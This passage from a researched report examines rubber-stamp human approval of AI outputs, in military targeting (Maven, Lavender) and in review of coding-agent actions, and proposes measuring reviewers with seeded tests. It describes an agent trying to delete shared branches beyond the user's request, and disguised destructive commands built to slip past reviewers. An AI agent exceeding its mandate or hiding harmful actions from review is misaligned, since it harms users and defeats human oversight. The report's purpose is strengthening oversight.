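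A person still accepts the detection as a target, chooses the weapon and gives the order, but it may be a different person from before. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a 2026 book on Maven, says in an interview (Hendrix 2026, *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*) that Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the project, wanted to bypass the intelligence staff and deliver AI directly to the people running operations. In the drone crews of 2012, analysts interpreted the picture and somebody else decided whether to strike. If operators get detections straight from software, they decide sooner but may lose the analyst's second opinion.

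The military has since begun using language models for part of the paperwork. In an NPR interview reproduced in Stealth Edit Watch's *NPR Removes Mention of Bloomberg Journalist's Role*, Manson says that Anthropic's model Claude can help with every step needed to get sign-off on a target, except the sign-off itself. Claude's future in the system is uncertain because the Pentagon told its suppliers to remove it from their military products after Anthropic refused to drop contract terms restricting its use in fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Anthropic is challenging this in court.

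### Targets processed and targets struck

The best-known figures for Maven's speed come from Manson. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) cites her as reporting that the system takes in more than 179 data feeds, and that it could process about 1,000 targets a day before it used language models and 5,000 a day with them. According to CSIS, the claim of a fivefold gain comes from one anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which produced Maven's vision models.

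That agency's former director, Vice Adm. Whitworth, gave a much higher figure. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) quotes him as saying that Maven could make 1,000 targeting decisions in an hour, "choosing and dismissing targets on the battlefield". The two officials were probably counting different things, since dismissing a target takes less work than preparing a strike on one.

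These are all claims about capacity. The number of targets struck is better documented because the United States used Maven in its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. The table draws on CSIS, Terrill's *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (2026), Al-Monitor (2026) and Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*.

| What the figure counts | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Targets the system could process in a day, without language models | about 1,000 | GZERO Media |
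| The same, with language models | about 5,000 | GZERO Media |
| Targets struck in Iran in the first 24 hours | over 1,000 | CSIS |
| Targets struck in the first 96 hours | over 2,000 | Terrill |
| Targets struck in about the first month | 11,000 | Democracy Now! |
| Targets struck per day after three weeks | 300 to 500 | Al-Monitor |

After the first day, US forces struck targets at 6% to 10% of the rate at which Maven could supposedly process them. The supply of aircraft and weapons limits strikes, as does the number of targets commanders want to hit. Manson cautions that even the first day's 1,000 targets were not necessarily due to AI, because planners may have chosen many of them before the war.

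The difference affects estimates of how rushed the approvers were. In exercises, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps has used Maven with a targeting cell of about 20 people. If each person in such a cell spent twelve hours a day only checking targets, the cell would have 240 person-hours a day. With 5,000 nominations, each would get just under three minutes of one person's time. With 400, each would get 36 minutes. The true load lies somewhere between the number of nominations and the number of strikes, since people also have to look at the targets they reject. The Pentagon has not published how many nominations each person handles, so outsiders cannot tell whether three minutes or 36 is closer to the truth.

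### Clicking "accept"

Manson describes an army artillery targeter who distrusted the software at first but came round to it. Eventually he found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets came up on his screen, with little indication of why the software had chosen them. GZERO Media's summary of her account adds that people are becoming less able to verify targets as the process speeds up.

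The US military maintains that commanders always make the final decision. This is consistent with the targeter's account, because he was accepting potential targets and someone more senior may have reviewed each one before anyone fired. But the senior reviewer would see a target that a trained person had already accepted, and might reasonably assume that the targeter had checked it. If each person relies on the other to check, two approvals can be less thorough than a single careful one.

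One man's recollection isn't enough to establish how common this is, or how many of the targets he accepted were wrong. He may have stopped checking because the software was nearly always right. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, argues more generally that commanders and operators may become too willing to defer to AI-generated targets they are supposed to confirm independently. Futurism's *The Military's AI Fever Is Leading Into Disaster, Critics Say* quotes its analysis.

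### Lavender and the 20-second check

The most detailed allegations of hurried approval concern Israel. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published *"Lavender"* in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, and its Hebrew partner Local Call. He had interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the Gaza war and said they were directly involved in using AI to choose targets.

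According to the officers, a system called Lavender scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Commanders set the score that made someone a potential target, and at one point the list of potential targets held about 37,000 names.

Abraham reports that early in the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender was correct about 90% of the time. The army then approved it for wide use, and officers no longer had to examine the raw intelligence behind each name. They mostly checked that the target was a man, since the armed groups have no women in their ranks. One officer, whom Airwars also quotes, said he spent 20 seconds on each target and did dozens a day, and described his contribution as "a stamp of approval".

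At 20 seconds each, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. If 10% of the names were wrong, the list contained about 3,700 people with only loose links to the armed groups, or none. Checking that each target was male would catch only the women among them. The 3,700 is a rough figure because the error rate came from an early sample and the threshold changed afterwards. The army also didn't attack everyone on the list.

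Random sampling is a sound way to measure a filter's errors, and it apparently worked here. But the 10% error rate was then treated as a reason to check individual names less, when it could equally have been a reason to check them more. The people who set the policy still had to decide how many wrongly identified people they would accept, because a sample can't determine that.

The Israeli military denied the central claims. It said that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said that analysts must independently examine each target to verify that it meets the legal definition. In both accounts people looked at the system's output, but the accounts differ on what those people did.

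The accounts of six officers with first-hand knowledge are good evidence that some units worked this way, but the officers spoke anonymously and their accounts cannot show how typical their experience was. Later reporting has not settled the question. Airwars returned to the subject in March 2026 but relied on the same 20-second quotation. It also noted that Israel had never officially accepted killing civilians in strikes on targets that AI had identified.

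### How approval can lose its substance

In both accounts, a person can still reject a nomination but gradually stops having much reason to. This begins when nominations increase and the same staff have less time for each. With three minutes instead of 36, a reviewer can check that the box is in the right place but does not have time to look at earlier video of the building or ask a colleague who lives there.

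The approver also needs a separate source to check the platform's output against. If the same platform draws the box, supplies the label, summarises the reports and drafts the request for approval, an early mistake may appear in all four, which will then seem to confirm one another. Officials told Terrill's newspaper group that Maven processes about 6 million pages of text a day, far more than anyone could read to check its summaries.

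The worst strike of the Iran war may illustrate this. On the war's first morning, American forces hit an elementary school in Minab and killed at least 175 people, most of them girls aged seven to twelve, according to *Kill Chain* (Baker, 2026). Al-Monitor reports that the school occupied a former military complex. If the targeting data still listed the building under its old use, someone who checked the strike against that data would have found no error. Only a separate source, such as a recent picture of the playground, could have revealed the mistake. It is not known whether this is what happened. At the end of March, the Pentagon was investigating whether Maven had played any role.

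Pressure to keep pace further weakens human review of targets. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, says that AI has cut some processes from hours or days to seconds, and presents this as an achievement. An officer in such an organisation has to explain holding up a target for an hour, but may never learn that a target approved in 20 seconds was a bad one. Automation bias, the tendency to trust automated outputs too readily, also encourages quick approval.

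The approver remains officially responsible throughout. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article of that name. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, a human operator who had little control over a failure absorbs the blame for it, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Elish's examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447. Public accounts of both focused more on the operators' and pilots' mistakes than on the automation they were struggling with.

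The idea fits fairly well with the position of a targeter who clicks "accept", but so far it is only a prediction. In the American cases that Airwars has documented, no individual approver seems to have publicly taken the blame, and it has been hard to establish who was responsible at any level.

### The case that the software improves decisions

Human targeting without AI sets a poor standard. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, some drones recorded video around the clock that nobody reviewed. A person who approves a strike with every available source on one map should, other things being equal, decide better than one who has only half of them, on printouts from different rooms. CSIS stresses that the map can also show friendly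 forces and civilian populations.

The strongest argument is that software can speed up targeting a great deal without anyone thinking less, because it can take over the work of gathering data. Cukor says that people used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and only 3% analysing it.

His own percentages show that this has a limit. Suppose a target used to take 100 minutes, 97 to gather the data and three to analyse it. If software cuts the gathering to seven minutes, the whole job takes ten, and the analyst still has three minutes to think. That matches the tenfold gain CSIS reports for computer vision. But CSIS also reports a further fivefold gain from language models, which would cut the whole job to two minutes, less than the analysis alone used to take. Even if gathering took no time, three minutes of analysis would limit the total gain to about 33-fold, short of the 50-fold gain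 that the two CSIS figures imply together.

If these figures are roughly right, part of the gain must come from the model doing some of the analysis or from people doing less of it. The calculation can't be exact, because Cukor's percentages were a remark in an interview and the speed claims come from people with an interest in the programme. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, also claims a factor of 50. He gives the example of one person who did the work for about 2,000 targets in two weeks. At twelve hours a day, that is about five minutes per target.

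There is little evidence about the quality of the resulting decisions. In its 2023–24 exercises, the 18th Airborne Corps used about 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had over 2,000. But CSIS reports no error rate for either cell, and an exercise has no real bystanders whose deaths would reveal a mistake. CSIS bases its claim that the system can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality" on users' ability to validate the AI's labels. The coding testers who approved 86% of planted dangerous commands could also have rejected them, so the ability to reject a label is weak evidence that people use it well.

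Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians. The company and the Pentagon declined to comment when Al-Monitor asked how the system had performed in Iran.

### Somalia before and after Maven

In November 2026 Airwars, a non-profit organisation that tracks civilian harm from military action, and the news site The Intercept published *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation by Airwars reporter Namir Shabibi. He tried to test the claim of fewer civilian deaths against a real campaign by comparing the two years before Maven arrived at Baledogle airbase in Somalia, where US special forces were stationed, with the two years after. He took the arrival date, December 2017, from Manson's reporting. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) summarises the results.

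| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum number of civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Share of strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike (calculated) | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, but most of the increase came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. Of the 54 additional deaths, about 35 can be attributed to the extra strikes and 19 to the higher number of deaths per strike.

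The evidence for the second part is weak. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. If the risk per strike hadn't changed, chance alone would produce a gap that large perhaps one time in four.

The comparison also can't separate Maven's effect from that of other changes. Shortly before the software arrived, President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, a strike had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration relaxed those rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. It also used more private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the danger of each one. The Nation's *Trump's Killing Spree in Somalia Is Just One Assault* counts 48 strikes in Barack Obama's eight years and 219 in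 Trump's first four, an increase from about six a year to 55. Intelligence on the ground was also poor. The Nation's *Death From Above* reports that a senior Somali security official said there wasn't enough of it to justify air strikes.

The Intercept acknowledges these other causes and says it is almost impossible to establish the software's role because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. It also concludes that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm. That is fair, but if Maven had made each strike somewhat safer, the looser rules could have hidden the improvement.

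Maven may also have contributed to the larger number of strikes, since finding more targets was one of its purposes. In that case it could have led to more civilian deaths without making any strike less accurate. The number of errors per strike would not reflect this increase, just as a steady revert rate does not reflect a growing number of faulty code changes.

It is unclear how well the early models worked in Somalia. Manson reports that they detected fewer than 30% of objects in unfamiliar terrain, and at times fewer than 10%. They may have done better in Somalia, because the developers first trained them on thousands of hours of drone video from there. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that the country was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars. She adds that mistakes there carried less risk for the programme.

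The counts also have problems. When the Somalia database opened, The Intercept (2020) reported that Airwars draws on official statements, local and international news, social media and military documents that journalists have obtained. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that other countries' forces also operate in Somalia, so the database may attribute some of their strikes to the United States.

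It is also unclear which deaths the investigation includes. Its minimum for the two periods together is 104. But Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, an archived page from late 2025, gives a minimum of 91 for the whole campaign since 2007, counting incidents that US forces had confirmed or for which Airwars rated the reporting as at least fair. The investigation must therefore use a broader definition or revised records. US forces had confirmed five civilian deaths. If the true number is close to Airwars' lower figure, then whether or not it used AI, the military was missing most of the civilian deaths it caused.

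### A correct detection at Barisha

One case from the same investigation is more informative about approval than the totals. One night in October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of the surveillance was aimed at the compound. About 300 metres away, two farm workers were driving their friend Barakat home from an olive press.

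Drawing on Manson's book, Shabibi (2026) reports in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* that Maven's software then detected a vehicle the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed the two friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm and part of the use of his left hand. The US military rejected his claim of harm. After an NPR investigation, it opened a second review but never released the results.

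The software succeeded by the usual measure, because it detected a real vehicle. If the men were civilians, as Barakat says, the mistake was a person's decision that the vehicle was a threat, and better detection would not have helped them. The software gave the commander a new decision to make in the middle of a raid, and since nobody had been watching the vehicle, he probably knew little about where it had come from or who was in it.

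Accuracy figures for object recognition don't measure this kind of failure. Finding an extra truck helps only if someone has the time and information to work out whose it is. The published accounts don't include how long the commander had, what else he could see, or whether he would have noticed the vehicle anyway.

### Strikes with no record of whether AI was used

To find out whether Maven makes strikes more or less dangerous, an investigator would need to compare strikes that used it with similar strikes that did not, in the same place and under the same rules. The US military apparently can't identify which strikes used it.

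On the night of 2 February 2024, US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that computer vision had helped identify them. One strike hit a parked car and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away. The military later accepted that it had killed him unintentionally and sent his family a letter of condolence.

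When Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI had contributed to the error, a spokesperson first said there was no indication that anyone had used AI at any point in the targeting, but then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of those Moore had described. The second answer makes the first weak evidence that AI was not involved. Airwars has also read hundreds of the military's civilian harm assessments and found none that examined the technology used to select the target.

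Without a record of which strikes began with the software, a developer can't retrain a model on its mistakes, and a commander can't learn which kinds of nomination deserve more time. Keeping such a record should be feasible, since the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency already puts a standard notice on AI-generated intelligence products.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". It also requires realistic testing, trained operators and controls that operators can readily understand.

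The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. A semi-autonomous weapon, which engages only targets that an operator has selected, does not need this approval.

Maven Smart System is software for planning and decisions, and a person selects the target, so it falls outside the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon. The directive has no separate category for decision aids, but its definition of semi-autonomous weapons includes those that point out possible targets to an operator. A lawyer might argue that Maven becomes part of such a weapon when linked to a missile. This would change little, because the main condition is that the operator keeps control over the choice of target, and a targeter who clicks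 "accept" formally keeps that control. Bot Mutiny reports a similar gap at the United Nations, where the definition under discussion for a treaty on autonomous weapons covers only systems that both select and strike a target.

The directive doesn't set a minimum time for a decision, limit how many targets one person may approve in a day, or require a source of evidence independent of the software. The Pentagon chose the word "appropriate" deliberately, since a crew defending a ship against incoming missiles can't take as long to decide as a crew planning to bomb a bridge next week. The law of war separately obliges attackers to take feasible precautions to verify their targets, but it doesn't set numerical requirements either.

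*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an opinion article in Foreign Policy In Focus, points out that no rule requires the Pentagon to pause, commission an independent audit and report publicly after a strike causes grave civilian harm. A commander who allowed 20 seconds per target would not break any numerical limit in the directive. No one would have to decide whether 20 seconds was appropriate unless somebody investigated a strike that went wrong.

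## Telling real review from routine approval

Users of Claude Code approve almost every permission prompt they see. Anthropic put the share at 93% in March 2026 and at 97% in its August announcement. The company thinks many users click through by reflex because of "approval fatigue". A high approval rate is weak evidence of this, though the company may well be right.

In the running example, the filter sends reviewers 2,018 actions a day, of which 18 are harmful. A perfect reviewer would stop those 18 and approve the other 2,000, for an approval rate of 99.1%. A reviewer who catches 60% of the harmful actions and wrongly stops 5% of the harmless ones approves 94.5%. A reviewer who catches only 20% and wrongly stops 0.5% approves 99.3%, so a manager judging by approval rate would think this reviewer was almost perfect.

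Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work. The same people evidently do read proposals about what the agent should build. But a user may reject a safe plan because it uses the wrong database, so the comparison doesn't show that users should have refused 39% of permission prompts.

The 97% approval rate also leaves out every action that ran without a prompt, so it no longer reflects users who have given up on reviewing. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some system commands run without approval, and nearly all of those rules were broad enough to cover almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

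Review is nominal oversight when it continues as a procedure but no longer catches a useful share of errors. Organisations can check for this in several other ways, most of them inexpensive.

### Time, overrides, agreement, reasons and queue age

Software can record how long each request stays on the screen. A very short time rules out some kinds of checking, since nobody can open and read a file in two seconds, or examine the intelligence behind a target in the 20 seconds that an Israeli officer described. A long time proves less, because the reviewer may have been doing something else, and a reviewer who knows that the manager looks for a five-second minimum can wait five seconds before approving. No single minimum suits every decision, either. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) points out that confirming that a photo shows someone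 driving takes less time than judging whether the driver is breaking the law. Comparing one reviewer's times across different items is more useful. Three seconds is enough for a request to list a folder, but spending the same time on a request to delete a database suggests that the reviewer isn't reading.

The override rate is the share of the machine's proposals that people reject, so it has the same weakness as the approval rate. It can also reflect pressure from managers more than reviewers' judgement. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups, which received different levels of help. Advisers had the authority to change the result, but the EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above. A low override rate in such an office would not mean that the advisers agreed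 with the algorithm. Setting a target for overrides would not help either, because reviewers could meet it by rejecting harmless requests.

Giving the same items to two people separately shows how much a decision depends on who is on duty. When harm is rare, though, the two will agree on nearly everything whatever they do. If each stops 1% of actions at random, they agree on 98% of them (0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

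κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 for these two reviewers and 1 for a pair who always agree and sometimes say "stop". Reviewers with a high kappa can still be wrong, since two people with the same training may overlook the same things.

Double review can also give a rough estimate of how many harmful actions both reviewers missed. Suppose one reviewer catches 10 and the other catches 12, with 8 in common. The second reviewer found 8 of the first one's 10, or 80%. If the second reviewer also caught about 80% of all the harmful actions, there were about 15 in total. Together the reviewers caught 14, so about one escaped both. The true number is probably higher, because both reviewers tend to catch the obvious ones.

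A written reason can be good evidence that the reviewer read the material. Someone who writes "The user asked to remove temporary files, but this folder holds invoices" almost certainly opened the folder, whereas anyone could write "looks fine" without opening it. But reviewers can paste the same sentence every time, or have a language model write it. If the software displays its own explanation, they may just repeat it, including any mistakes. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for invented patients. The clinicians chose less accurately when the software gave a wrong recommendation with a simple explanation.

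The age of the oldest item in the queue shows whether reviewers are keeping up, but not whether they do so by rushing. Australia's Robodebt scheme (2016–2019) compared tax and welfare records and sent debt notices to people whose reported incomes didn't match. Staff were supposed to check the notices, but internal targets rewarded volume over accuracy, and many employees processed them without proper review, so the queue may have shown no backlog throughout. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" as a way for groups of agents to fail. The age of the queue will reveal this only if reviewers keep checking items properly when they fall behind.

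These measures describe how reviewers work, but they can't show how much harm reviewers miss, because nobody knows which of the approved items were harmful.

### Planted threats in airport X-ray screening

An organisation can tell real review from routine approval with seeded tests, which are known bad items placed in the review stream to see whether reviewers catch them. Airports have used such tests for about 25 years. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reported that the US Federal Aviation Administration was introducing Threat Image Projection (TIP), a system to make screeners more diligent and record their responses.

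The software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the software immediately shows whether it planted a threat. If it did, the screener examines the bag again without the planted image; otherwise, staff search the bag. The software counts every planted threat as a hit or a miss.

The largest test of these scores is *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues. It covers about 1.2 million planted threats shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years, in 2.9% of bags.

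They first measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between screeners and not from luck with easy or hard images. To estimate it, they repeatedly split each screener's tests into two random halves and checked how well the scores on one half matched those on the other. About 100 tests per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for rough comparisons. For decisions with consequences, such as compulsory retraining, the usual advice is at least 0.8. If r is the reliability of a set of tests, a set k times as long has a reliability of

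kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

so 200 tests would give about 0.82. This formula matched the airport's data closely. But as the average detection rate climbed past 90%, scores bunched together near the top, and the number of tests needed for 0.7 rose from 93 to 189 per half-year. More than half of the screeners did not get that many.

Buser and colleagues then compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which auditors tried to get real prohibited items past the checkpoint. A screener's odds of passing a covert test were nearly 50% higher for each standard deviation increase in TIP score. Screeners caught only 79% of the real items, less than their TIP scores implied. TIP scores are therefore a reasonable way to compare screeners or follow them over time, but they overstate how many real threats screeners would catch.

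Because the tests run throughout a shift, they can also show when performance drops. CASRA (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss security research centre, describes a study of TIP data in which detection began to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high. It fell by only 2% at first, then declined faster.

### What 50 planted errors can show

Suppose the organisation in the running example plants 50 harmful actions among those its filter flags, and reviewers catch 30. The best estimate of their detection rate is 60%. The usual formula for a 95% interval is

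0.6 ± 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50)

which gives 46% to 74%. The Wilson interval, a version that works better for small samples, gives 46% to 72%.

This range is wide, but it rules out the 13.6% that Anthropic's coding testers managed. Combined with a filter that catches 90% of harmful actions, it means the whole system stops between 42% and 65% of them. If reviewers catch 25 of the next 50, the manager can't conclude that they have got worse, because chance alone often produces a difference that large.

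Narrowing the interval to about five percentage points either way takes around 370 tests. If each of the 20 reviewers gets three tests a day, in addition to about 100 real items, the team will finish in just over six days. At two minutes each, the tests use two of the team's 120 daily reviewing hours. Judging individuals takes longer, since a reviewer needs about 33 working days to complete 100 tests.

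The organisation also has to count false alarms. Airports find this difficult because screeners stop many bags for ordinary items such as large bottles of liquid, and Buser and colleagues had no usable false alarm rate. Counting should be easier with agents, because a colleague can check a sample of the stopped actions and decide which were harmless.

### Whether planted errors resemble real ones

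Some screeners say they recognise planted threats because the images look artificial. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) tested 83 professional screeners on 600 images from a real airport. About one image in six had a visible fault, such as a bomb that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe or lay at a different angle from everything else in the tray. Odd angles made threats easier to find, but the overall effect was small. Without them, screeners at the airport would have missed an estimated 12.8% of planted threats instead of 11.7%.

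The choice of bag mattered much more. When the researchers left out bags with little in them, the detection rate was about ten percentage points lower. The software picks bags at random, whereas someone smuggling a bomb would probably pack it in a cluttered one.

A blatantly destructive command from an AI agent is the equivalent of a nearly empty bag, but many real mistakes are less obvious. Anthropic describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of the code). The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. A reviewer has to compare the command with the request to recognise the problem.

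Suppose 25 of the 50 planted actions are blatant and 25 are subtle, and reviewers catch 23 of the blatant ones and seven of the subtle ones. They still catch 30 out of 50, but their detection rates are 92% for blatant actions and 28% for subtle ones. If four-fifths of real harmful actions are subtle, reviewers will catch about 41% overall, well below the 60% they caught in the test. The organisation should therefore report the two rates separately and draw as many test cases as it can from its own past incidents. Even these will be too easy on average, because somebody noticed every one of them.

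### How testing changes reviewers

Testing is partly meant to change behaviour. People miss more targets when targets are rare, so airports plant threats to make them more common, and the instant feedback helps keep screeners motivated. In the running example, 60 planted actions a day would outnumber the 18 real harmful actions by more than three to one and raise the harmful share of the queue from 0.9% to 3.8%. Reviewers would probably catch more real harm as a result. A company that tests for only one week will therefore measure its reviewers under better conditions than they normally work in, a problem that permanent testing avoids.

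Reviewers also get used to the tests. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, each type of X-ray machine used about 1,000 threat images, and the airport replaced at least 10% of them a year. Detection rose over the four years, but the researchers couldn't tell how much of the rise came from skill and how much from familiarity with the images. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends a large library of threats representative of what screeners have to find. If a company plants the same ten commands every month, its tests will soon measure how well reviewers remember those commands.

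Some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their scores, which gives colleagues a reason to warn one another about the tests. Screeners may also come to see their whole job as finding planted images, and assume that a bag is safe once the system reports that it contains none. Buser and colleagues therefore want airports to continue their covert tests, which keep screeners expecting real threats and also cover hand searches. A company could run a similar test by having an employee direct a real AI agent to attempt something forbidden in a copy of its live system. That would test the filter, the reviewer and the stop button together.

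### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act contains the best-known legal requirement for human oversight of AI. The requirement applies to "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, education, migration and access to essential services. Ordinary coding agents would usually fall outside this category, and the Act doesn't cover systems used only for military purposes.

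According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures have to suit the system's risks, its autonomy and its context. The provider can build them into the system, or specify them for the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The people in charge of oversight must be able, as far as appropriate and proportionate, to:

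- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it, with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts safely

Remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, has a stricter rule. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

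These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amending regulation took effect on 27 July. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules for stand-alone systems now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products from 2 August 2028. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) adds that the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to set out how providers can comply. A duty to support the AI literacy of staff already applies.

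Article 14 doesn't specify what share of errors overseers must catch or require anyone to test the overseers. A regulator could argue that nobody can show that oversight is effective without measuring it, and the coming standards might state this too. For now, a provider could supply a clear display, a stop button and a warning about automation bias without knowing what share of errors reviewers catch.

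*Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the duty to enable awareness of automation bias will be hard to enforce, and that the law concentrates on providers and so neglects design and context as causes of the bias. An inspector can check that a company trained its staff about the bias, but has no obvious way to check that they remain aware of it late in the working day. Awareness may not help much either. The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Wrong suggestions made them significantly less accurate, whatever their experience.

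European aviation rules go further. According to Buser and colleagues, the EU requires extra training for any screener whose TIP score falls below a set threshold. The rule is based on measured detection, although TIP images are somewhat easier to detect than real threats.

### Whether oversight rules achieve their aim

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, doubts that requirements like Article 14 work. Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and found two flaws. First, people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them, and when they override an algorithm, they often make the result worse. Second, as a result, having a person nominally in charge makes faulty algorithms look acceptable and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm. Policies that demand "meaningful" oversight generally don't define the word.

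In the running example, false reassurance could cancel the benefit of checking. The filter and the reviewers together stop 54% of harmful actions. If managers feel safe enough to give the agents wider access, and harmful actions rise from 20 to 44 a day as a result, about 20 will get through, as many as with the original access and no checking. If reviewers catch only 13.6% of the harmful actions the filter flags, a rise from 20 to 23 has the same effect. Green's second objection is therefore strongest where review is weakest, and an organisation without seeded tests cannot tell whether its review is weak.

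Later evidence partly supports him. The EDPS describes an experiment by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, with 1,400 professionals who made hiring and lending decisions. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from a system without that protection. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness. This is evidence against relying on human oversight to prevent discrimination. It is weaker evidence about the review of agents' commands, where the employer and the reviewer usually share an interest in preventing damage, such as the loss of a customer database.

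The EDPS accepts much of this criticism but thinks oversight can help under four conditions, which it takes from Sterz and colleagues (2024): overseers need a way to intervene, the information to judge the system's decisions, real freedom to override them, and intentions that fit the role. Polish job advisers often lacked the freedom to override the system. Robodebt staff had it in theory, but were under pressure to work quickly to meet targets. The EDPS also wants oversight to be one safeguard among several and not an excuse to deploy a defective system.

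These conditions are necessary but not sufficient. Anthropic's testers seem to have met the first three, yet they approved most of the planted commands. They may have lacked the fourth, but that is hard to tell without looking at what they caught.

Green would require a government agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce empirical evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review and approve the case before the agency could use the algorithm. Policymakers have been slow to adopt this approach. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, says human review is fast becoming the default safeguard in American policy on government AI.

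Seeded tests could supply some of the evidence that Green wants, and a company could run them before giving its agents access to live systems. They work best where people agree on the right answer. Nearly everyone would agree, for example, that an agent shouldn't delete customer records without permission. A benefits office would find it much harder to plant a wrong decision about how much help an unemployed person deserves, because its own advisers might disagree about whether the decision was wrong.

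## Limiting how much each reviewer has to decide

A manager who learns from seeded tests that too many harmful actions are getting through may respond by sending more actions to human reviewers. This can backfire when reviewers run out of time, as the comparison of filter settings showed. It can also backfire when they have enough time, because a reviewer who has just approved 200 harmless requests may no longer be reading when a harmful one arrives.

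### A simulated reviewer who gets tired

In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), Turan, an independent researcher, modelled this effect for coding agents. Turan wrote and labelled 125 actions that an agent might take, of which 42 were safe, 52 needed approval and 31 should be blocked. Most were deliberately hard to judge, and some were disguised, such as a file-deletion command hidden in encoded text. Software gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100 and escalates those at or above a threshold, while the rest run without review.

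The simulated reviewer is perfect at first and then tires. If ℓ is the action's place in the sequence of reviews, the chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous one is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))
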